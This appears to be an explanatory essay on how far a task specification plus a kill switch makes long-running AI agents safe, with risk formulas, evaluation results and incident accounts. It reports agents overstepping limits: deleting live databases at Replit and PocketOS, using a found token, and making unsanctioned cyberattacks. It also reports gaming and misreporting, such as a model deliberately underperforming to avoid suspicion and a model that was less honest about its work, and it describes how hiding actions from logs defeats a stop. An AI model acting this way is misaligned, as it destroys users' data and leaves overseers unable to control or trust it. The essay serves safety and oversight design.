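# Task specification plus a kill switch: how much safety they give for long-horizon AI agents

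## What the arrangement is and what has to go right

Under task specification plus a kill switch, a person gives an AI agent an objective and some limits, lets it work for hours or days without approving each step, and keeps the right to stop it. For example, at six in the evening an engineer asks an agent to cut her company's monthly cloud storage bill by deleting files that nobody needs. She tells it to leave alone customer data, anything changed in the past ninety days, and any file whose purpose is unclear, and asks for a summary by eight the next morning. She then goes home, but can halt the job from her phone.

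An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions in a loop, called the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold). The model only produces text. To find out what the storage account contains, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, such as a command to list one folder. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. The harness logs in to the storage account with its own credentials, so any request that goes beyond what those credentials allow fails. The cleanup is a long-horizon task, meaning that it has many steps that depend on one another and runs for hours or days with little human input.

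The task specification is everything the engineer tells the agent at the start: the objective, the limits, the permissions stated in words, and the conditions for stopping or asking. A kill switch is any means by which people can end or pause the work while it is running. A soft stop is an instruction, such as typing "stop", that the harness passes to the model, and it works only if the model complies. A hard stop acts outside the model, by ending the agent's process, revoking its credentials or cutting its connection, so it doesn't need the model's cooperation. The advantage of a soft stop is that a compliant model can finish the file it is moving and report where it left off. After a hard stop, the engineer may have to work that out herself.

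### Three ways of supervising

The engineer could have supervised the job more closely. If she approves every action, the harness shows her each tool call and waits, so no file is deleted until she agrees. Harm then requires both her and the agent to make a mistake. If she follows the agent's log and can interrupt it, the agent acts without waiting for her, so an action can do damage before she reacts. If she reads only the result, she learns at eight what happened overnight. By then the kill switch has no work left to stop, and her only protection is what she wrote at six plus any backups.

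She is asleep for most of the overnight job, which is nominally one she watches as it runs. Unless a colleague on shift or a monitoring program follows the log for her, she is in effect only reading the result.

People give up step-by-step approval largely because there are too many steps. An agent working on a big storage account can make thousands of tool calls, and someone who had to approve each one would be up all night while the agent waited for her answers. She would also judge badly, because a request to delete one folder out of thousands means little to someone who has not followed the work before it. After a few hundred harmless requests, she would probably click "yes" out of habit.

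Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) documents the shift among users of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so at least some of them were watching the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found a similar pattern among the agents that other businesses build on its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approval becomes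 less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who allow more independence anyway, may bring the harder tasks.

Anthropic concludes from this that a rule requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its detailed evidence also comes from programming, where people can test an agent's output before releasing it. It accepts that people may be slower to move from approving actions to monitoring them where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even within software work, deleting files is harder to check by testing, because nobody can undo a permanent deletion.

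### How long a task an agent can finish

The temptation to stop approving grows with the length of the jobs that agents can do. The usual measure of that length is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It runs each agent six times on every task. Then it fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, for a task that takes a human time t:

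p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The fitted number a reflects the agent's general strength, and b reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the t at which p is one half, where log t = a/b.

In March 2025 a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In the press, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a looser figure of about a working week and added that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

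The pace of growth is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under several assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times carried a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people. Equal ratios between horizons also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily after that. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

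The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled human, though people often mistake it for how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent could do 27 hours' worth of skilled human work, or make 27 hours' worth of mistakes, in one night.

Measured running times were far shorter. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile (exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At the time, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The two quantities are not directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the company takes them together as a sign that people give models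 less latitude than the models can handle. The data cover only interactive sessions and are almost a year old.

A horizon is also a poor guide to what people can safely delegate. In a METR (2026) note, one of the original researchers warned that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a new task of that length cannot be sure which group it belongs to. METR also cannot provide a horizon at 99% reliability, because that would take, by the researcher's estimate, about 300 highly varied tasks in each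 band of length.

Horizons are much shorter on everyday work. The writer Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal summarises, used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate horizons at 80% success on real tasks, and got about nine minutes for Google DeepMind and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

None of these figures measures harm. An agent that fails to finish the cleanup has wasted a night, but one that deletes the wrong archive may well have cut the bill as asked, and an automatic scorer that checked only the bill would mark the run as a success. So the time horizon helps predict how long people will leave agents alone, but not how much damage an agent will do in that time.

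### The remaining risk

The arrangement has two sources of safety. The specification lowers the chance that the agent starts on a harmful course; call that chance q. The kill switch prevents some share of the harm that would follow; call that share s. What remains is

q(1 − s)

as a fraction of the harm that such a course would do if nobody could stop it. Multiplying by the size of that harm, in money or lost records, gives the expected loss. The formula leaves out any damage that the stop itself does, such as a database that the agent has moved only halfway.

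The agent can start on a harmful course by misreading the objective, misjudging what a file is for, following an instruction an outsider planted in a document, or pursuing something other than the task. This can happen at any point in the night, so q tends to grow with the number of steps.

Suppose that the storage account contains a folder of old records. No program has opened it for two years, and it is the only copy of accounts that the company must keep by law. At two in the morning the agent starts to delete it, file by file. For the kill switch to save a given file, four conditions have to hold:

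1. Someone, or a monitoring program, sees a sign of trouble early enough to act before that file is gone.
2. Someone decides to stop the agent. This is less automatic than it sounds, because a log entry about deleting an unused archive looks like the job going well.
3. The stop halts every running action, provided that the agent does nothing to resist. If the agent has ordered a bulk deletion from the storage provider, the provider's servers may carry on after the agent's own process has ended.
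4. The agent has not worked against the stop, for instance by ignoring a soft stop, leaving deletions out of its log or starting a second copy of itself somewhere else.

Now pick a file at random from everything the agent would destroy, giving costly files a proportionally greater chance. The share s is the probability that all four conditions hold for that file:

s = P(seen) × P(decided | seen) × P(complete | seen, decided) × P(unopposed | seen, decided, complete)

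The vertical bar means "given that", and every term assumes that a harmful course of action has begun. This way of counting also accounts for a late stop, since files already lost lower s and files that remain raise it.

The conditions after the vertical bars matter when estimating the terms. The third term is how often the stop is complete when an agent is, for example, in the middle of a bulk deletion and a person has just seen enough to be alarmed. A company may test its hard stop one afternoon on an idle agent and find that it works every time, but that test doesn't measure the third term. The second term depends on how clear the signs people see are, and what time of day they see them.

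Resistance by the agent is especially easy to miscount. An agent that keeps its deletions out of the log lowers the first term, the chance that anyone sees a sign of trouble. The runs in which somebody notices trouble are therefore disproportionately those in which the agent hid nothing. A company that looks only at those runs could find almost no resistance to its stops and wrongly conclude that its agents accept interruption, because it never noticed the uncooperative ones.

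Since no term can be greater than one, the product cannot exceed the smallest term. If that term is p, the remaining risk is at least q(1 − p), however much the other three improve. A hard stop that works within a second does not help the engineer if nobody looks at the log before eight. Her effort helps most where a term is low, because a term already close to one has little room to rise.

The specification and the switch also affect each other. The engineer could ask the agent to move files to a holding folder for a week before deleting them, or to send a report every hour. Either instruction would raise s by giving people more time or more to see. But a more careful specification tends to remove crude mistakes first, and a person glancing at a log is most likely to catch those. The remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to notice, so q falls and s may fall with it. The company would have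 to estimate s again after revising the specification, because the mix of mistakes would have changed.

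## Writing the task specification

The engineer's instruction was more careful than most, with an objective, three limits and a deadline for the summary. It would still have let the agent destroy the old accounts, because they weren't customer data, nobody had changed them in the past ninety days, and their purpose would have seemed clear, since they looked like an archive that no program used. A better specification lowers q, the chance that the agent starts on a harmful course, before anyone has to watch a log.

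### From an instruction to a specification

A usable specification covers seven things, and her instruction left out several of them. The table shows the instruction rewritten line by line, with invented figures and folder names.

| Part | What she told the agent | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Cut the monthly bill by deleting files that nobody needs. | Bring next month's projected bill below $8,000 by deleting files that nobody needs. If you are unsure about a file, keep it, even if the bill stays higher. |
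| Test of completion | None | The provider's estimate is below $8,000, no limit has been broken, and a list gives the reason for each deletion. |
| Forbidden actions | Leave alone customer data and anything changed in the past ninety days. | Delete only inside "exports", "builds" and "old-reports". Leave files changed since 1 September and files with no other copy. Do not alter backups, logs or access rights. |
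| Resources | None | Use only the login "cleanup" and at most $50 of computing. |
| When to ask | Leave alone any file whose purpose is unclear. | Put unclear files on a list of questions and carry on with the rest. Ask before deleting any folder over 100 gigabytes. No answer means no. |
| When to stop | Send a summary by eight. | Stop at six in the morning, after deleting 5 terabytes, or as soon as any program reports a missing file. |
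| If the task is impossible | None | Stop, and report how far you got and what stood in the way. That is an acceptable result. |

Her first objective combined a goal with a means but didn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. If the agent runs out of obviously useless files at two in the morning and the bill is still high, it has to choose between them, and the added sentence specifies which. The target figure also gives the agent a point at which to stop, whereas an agent told only to "cut the bill" can always cut it further.

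The line on forbidden actions changes the most. "Customer data" requires a judgement about every file, but the agent or an ordinary program can check a folder name or a date. The new line also lists the places where the agent may delete, so anything the engineer forgot to mention is off limits by default. This probably reduces her savings, because any junk outside those three folders stays.

The lines on asking and stopping have to work while she is asleep. If the agent asks a question at 2 a.m. and has no rule for what to do if she doesn't answer, it must wait until morning or guess. The 5-terabyte cap limits the loss even if every other line is wrong. The last line gives the agent an acceptable way to fail. Without one, an agent in difficulty has only bad options, such as breaking a limit or misreporting the result.

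### Limits that nobody wrote down

Even the longer version doesn't forbid the agent from emailing every department to ask which files they need, or from installing software on the company's servers. A human contractor would understand most such limits without being told, and no author could list them all.

In tests of hacking skill, agents can go far beyond what anyone asked. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes recent incidents in which people prompted AI systems only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and the systems attacked real targets outside it. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. The institute then ran simulated evaluations in which a language model played the outside world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks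 at a higher rate than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result measures what the model attempts, and ordinary users would see fewer such attacks. But the newer model did worse, so people writing task specifications can't count on each new model to supply the limits they leave out.

### Meeting the measure and missing the aim

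The storage bill is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the engineer wants. An agent could lower it by moving the files to another department's account, or to a class of storage where files are cheap to keep but expensive to read.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects recent cases of this kind. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An engineer reading the results of such a run would find nothing odd.

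Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment on how models come to behave this way. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

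To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of one model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents the grader favoured a certain habit, such as using double quotation marks in code, and the developer's leadership favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The documents described only preferences and never how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate what they read. The basic measure is

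gap = R(grader for, developer against) − R(grader against, developer for)

where R is the share of attempts that show the habit. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons the researchers used the difference in log-odds instead of the plain difference, because a habit that already appears in nearly every attempt has little room to become more common. The second party is there for a reason. In early trials with only one party's preference in the documents, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please the user. The researchers also checked the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it picked out the right party each time.

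They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. In a test closer to the engineer's situation, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

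These percentages don't apply to the models people use at work, which have had safety training. The trend is more useful, since developers keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. A limit in a specification resembles the promise in that test, because both are words that stand in the way of finishing the task. The table therefore includes "no limit has been broken" in the test of completion, so that a low bill reached by breaking a limit counts as a failure. How much the added words help is uncertain. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model partly because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt, or treat it as a test.

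### Obstacles the author did not foresee

At three in the morning the storage provider refuses to delete a large folder because somebody has locked it. The agent can leave the folder alone, add it to the list of questions, or look for a way round the lock, such as using a more powerful login it has found in a settings file. The agent often can't tell whether the lock is left over from an old project or protects something important. The specification doesn't mention locks, but getting past them would help the agent meet its objective.

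In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. One reason was the model's tendency to push ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it did this more than its predecessor, at times using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe, and that it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in "model laziness" but fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

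The improvement and the failure may well have the same cause, because an agent that gives up less easily will also try harder to get past a lock. The dishonesty makes the problem worse for anyone who relies on the agent's own report. In the storage example, the engineer should compare the list of deletions with the provider's records, which the agent doesn't write. She can also add a general rule that the agent must treat any refusal by another system as a limit and report it.

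### Limits that weaken over a long run

A limit stated clearly at the start of a job can have no effect hours later. The model has no memory of the job between steps, so the harness sends it the text of the work so far each time, and that text has a maximum length. When it grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. If the summary omits the limit, the model no longer receives it. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, lost its user's instruction in this way.

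A limit can also stay in the text and lose out. By then it is one sentence among thousands of lines of folder listings and cost estimates, most of which concern the objective. Suppose that the agent breaks a limit with probability e at each decision where the limit matters, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n such decisions without a breach is

(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, that chance is about 90% after 100 decisions, 37% after 1,000 and 14% after 2,000. So a limit that looks dependable in a one-hour trial could easily fail during an overnight run.

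Real breaches are probably correlated. An agent that has misread a limit will break it repeatedly, while one that has read it correctly may keep to it for the whole run, in which case the length of the run matters less than the formula predicts. A company can check how much length matters for its own agent by recording when breaches occur in long trial runs. If they become more frequent late in a run, the harness can repeat the limits at regular intervals, or the company can split the job into shorter runs that each begin with the full specification.

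### Limits in words and permissions in the harness

The limits described so far reach the model as text, so their effect depends on what else the model has read. Permissions apply regardless of what it has read, so if the login "cleanup" has no right to delete anything in the accounts folder, every request to do so will fail, whether it is the first or the two-thousandth.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a programming agent from the company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change (Fortune, 2025). He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him that a rollback, which returns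 a system to an earlier state, could not restore the data, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

Much of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's answers to his questions. The agent said it had "panicked" after some queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will give a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database, and called this "unacceptable".

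The freeze was only an instruction. The agent kept the same access to the live database, so the freeze worked only if the model followed the instruction every time. Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code, and none of these measures relies on a more strongly worded instruction.

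The engineer can turn much of her specification into permissions. The provider can restrict the login to three folders and deny it access to backups and logs. The harness can count the terabytes deleted, track spending and end the run at six. She can't do the same for "files that nobody needs", because login restrictions can't separate useless files from valuable ones in the same folder. A program can only partly check "no other copy", since it can search for identical files but may miss a copy in another format. Permissions are safer than written instructions for any limit a program can check, but limits that call for judgement still have to be put into words.

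A person has to set permissions correctly, and it is easy to give an agent an existing login without checking everything that login allows. An agent inclined to work round obstacles may also respond to a refused request by looking for another login. The specification should therefore include the general rule about refusals even when permissions enforce most of the limits.

### Correcting the specification while the agent works

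Sometimes the author notices a mistake in the specification only once the agent is working. On the train home, the engineer remembers that the tax adviser keeps invoices in "old-reports". She wants to change the job without ending it. Interruption is therefore a way to correct a specification as well as to stop an agent, but a correction is useful only if the agent incorporates it.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test of this called InterruptBench. They started from 165 tasks on websites of five kinds, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map service. A language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, which together meant the same as the original, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The later message makes one of three changes:

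- An addition supplies a requirement that the opening request left out, as with the engineer's invoices.
- A revision corrects a mistake, for example if she had written ninety days and meant a year.
- A retraction withdraws a condition that the user no longer wants.

The researchers first ran each agent on the opening request without interruption. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. The main measure was the share of tasks that ended as the corrected request required. They also recorded the share that did so within a given number of actions after the message, how many actions the agent took and how much text it produced. For comparison, they scored the uninterrupted runs against the corrected request.

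The table gives success rates for additions, worked out from the paper's counts, and for runs with three messages of mixed types.

| Model | Addition never sent | Addition sent | Three messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 14% |

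Revisions made an even larger difference. Opus met the corrected request in 2% of tasks without the message and in 54% with it. For retractions, runs without the message already did fairly well, and sending it mainly helped the agent finish sooner. An unnecessary condition therefore did less damage in these tasks than a missing or mistaken one, which favours starting with too many limits and withdrawing some later.

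A correction rarely made the result worse. The agent succeeded without the message and failed with it in only 20 of the 990 pairs of runs with additions. Agents that succeeded mostly did so within about ten actions of receiving the message. DeepSeek did slightly worse after a third message than after a second, while the Claude models improved with each one. Each message supplied information that the task required, so this improvement doesn't mean that frequent interruption helps an agent.

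Even the best model failed on almost half of the tasks after a single correction. It's hard to say how much of that was due to the interruption, because the agents in the comparison runs never received the missing information. A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete request from the start. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. On the other hand, the tasks were short, with a default maximum of 30 calls to the model, so the agents had much less earlier work to reconcile with the correction than they would in an overnight job.

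One failure in the study would matter a good deal in the storage account. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. According to the study, the agent may acknowledge such a message but leave the old address in the map's "From" field, and so report times for the wrong journey. The engineer's agent could likewise reply that it will spare the invoices but leave them on a list of files to delete that it made half an hour earlier. She would do better to pause the harness before sending the correction, have the agent remake the list, and check that the invoices are not on it before letting the job continue.

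## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Pausing the agent saves the tax adviser's invoices only if it hasn't deleted them yet. If it has, they are lost unless somebody can restore them. An action is reversible if somebody can restore exactly what was there before, compensable if a further action can make up for it at a limited and predictable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. The commit point is the moment after which whoever performed the action can no longer withdraw its outside effect. A stop prevents the harm if it takes effect before the commit point. After that, it can only prevent the agent's later actions.

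| Action | Class | Remedy | Commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Reversible | Bring back the earlier version | None, until someone else relies on the edited file |
| Moving a file to a holding folder | Reversible | Move it back | When the folder empties |
| Paying an invoice twice | Compensable | Get a refund | When the bank sends the money |
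| Reserving a server for a year | Compensable | Cancel and pay the fee | When the provider accepts the order |
| Sending an email | Irreversible | A second email, which can't make anyone forget the first | When the message leaves the company's mail server |
| Publishing customer data | Irreversible | Taking the page down, which leaves other people's copies | When the first outsider opens the page |

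*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale with five classes. It adds a class for actions with no effect, such as reading a file, and one for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person's help or an unlimited amount of work. Under its suggested policy, an agent may make restorable changes and report them afterwards. The agent must ask before a compensable action unless it has a pre-approved budget, and must ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from. It may never take an irreversible action on its own authority.

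### How the surroundings decide

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an action can be exactly undone only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. These conditions depend on the action's surroundings, so the same command can be reversible in one environment but not in another. For example, a deletion is reversible only if a backup exists, and the agent must be unable to reach that backup, or the same mistake could destroy both copies.

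In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* that an agent doing a clerical job had deleted University of Chicago law professor William Baude's current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox. If they had existed only on his laptop, the deletion could well have been permanent.

Even closing a browser tab can be undone in some cases but not others, so a harness that labels "close tab" as reversible will sometimes be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. The setups differed in several ways, so the browser may not explain why Safari's result differed.

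Undoing an agent's action can also destroy other people's work. In another of their tests, an agent edited a file, a person later edited the same file, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the person's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program did not complete the merge and left the file for a person to sort out. The test files were small and invented, but the engineer would likewise erase whatever her colleagues had saved overnight if she restored her whole storage account to its state at six in the evening.

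### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that many car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live database. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version that customers don't use. It ran into a credential that didn't match. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an API token, a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in his account. The agent sent a single request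 and Railway deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The volume held both the live database and its backups. The latest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and he spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When he posted about the deletion more than 30 hours after it happened, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Press reports of 30 hours of chaos take their figure from that post, and it doesn't measure how long the service was down.

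Railway recovered the data that weekend. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Before that, Crane had good reason to think for more than a day that the data was gone. The agent's request had also deleted the entries for the customer's backups, which made them look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. On the five-class scale, the deletion was hard to recover from, because PocketOS couldn't undo it but Railway could.

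Crane is the only source for several of the best-known details: the staging task, the mismatched credential, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose, the nine seconds and the age of the old backup. Railway confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the request took effect immediately and couldn't be undone. The two sides disagree about whether all tokens had that much access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab listed narrower ones but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which to choose. Crane also published the agent's "confession" to breaking its rules, but it is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access,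 it found it", according to Information Age.

Railway deleted the volume as soon as the agent sent the request, so even a hard stop a second later would have been too late. A person watching the agent's log could have prevented the deletion only by stopping the agent earlier, while it was looking for a token, and would have had to guess how the agent would use the token. For this database, the share of harm that a kill switch could prevent, s, was therefore close to zero, however good the switch was.

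### Buying time before the commit point

Railway's main remedy was to move the commit point. Its dashboard, the web page that people use, already held deletions for 48 hours, but the interface that programs use did not. Within a week, both had the same delay, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced. However, if the engineer holds her deletions for a week, her company pays for another week of storage and may keep personal data longer than the law allows. The agent must also not have permission to empty the holding area.

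A delay helps most with losses that people notice quickly. Crane knew within minutes that his database was gone, so 48 hours would have been plenty. Nobody had opened the engineer's old accounts for two years, so probably nobody would miss them during a week in a holding folder. For files like those, she needs somebody to read the list of deletions before the week is up.

The harness can likewise hold each payment or message in a queue and release it after an hour or once a person has looked at it. Until then, anyone can withdraw it. This is the only one of these measures that makes an email recoverable, and it works by delaying the email. An agent negotiating with a supplier would have to wait an hour between messages, and a payment held over a weekend might miss its due date. A company could reasonably exempt small payments and messages to its own staff.

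With a staging copy, the agent makes all its changes to a duplicate, and a person compares the duplicate with the original before applying anything. Railway offers a version of this for changes to a project's setup. A staging copy takes extra storage, and someone has to read the comparison, which can be very long if the agent has worked overnight. The original may also have changed in the meantime. The agent also has to be blocked from changing the original directly. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, but nothing stopped it from reaching the live database.

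Narrow credentials put some commit points out of the agent's reach instead of delaying them. A token that could only manage domains would have made the PocketOS request fail. Narrow credentials take time to set up, and a task stops whenever the agent needs a permission that nobody foresaw. They also limit only the logins the agent was given. The engineer could restrict the login "cleanup" to three folders and still lose everything if a more powerful login is stored in a file the agent can read, so she has to find and remove any such logins first.

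A deletion can be reversed if the data has a separate backup, meaning one under another login and preferably with another company. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the data of a $124 billion Australian fund, though no AI was involved. The deletion also reached Google's copies in other regions, and the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud without a backup at another provider, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). A second copy costs money, restoring it takes time, and any changes since the last backup are lost. The engineer wants to pay for less storage, so backing up every file she deletes forever would defeat the purpose, but keeping a cheap copy for a few months wouldn't.

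The remaining measure is to have the agent ask a person before irreversible actions and do everything else on its own. Each request makes the agent wait, possibly until morning if the job runs overnight. The measure also relies on somebody having sorted the actions correctly. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft labels for 481 agent tools with labels derived from the hints that tool makers supply, and the two sets differed for 118 tools. The draft labels are uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with the help of an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated most of the others as harder to undo.

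Asking for approval less often can also reduce protection. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different rules would have required approval. Some runs contained instructions planted by an attacker, and the researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

| When the rule asks | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions it would have held, of 29 |
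|---|---|---|
| Only before actions of high severity | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also before anything that could send out data the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |

Flagging each of the last 11 attacks depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. A page's address can contain confidential data, so opening the page can irreversibly disclose that data to whoever runs the site, even though the request looks harmless. The replay doesn't show how many of the 29 attacks a person would have refused, and people refuse very little.

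### What happens when agents ask too often

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they could say no when they had something substantial to judge.

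Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do programming work with an agent. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, and people guarding their own database would probably do better. It is harder to attribute the decline within sessions to low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout.

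Frequent requests also lead people to remove the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed the company's programming agent, Codex, to run any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule gives the agent nearly unlimited permission.

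### Automatic reviewers

All three companies behind these tools now let a second model answer most of the requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, because version control can usually undo the edits. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

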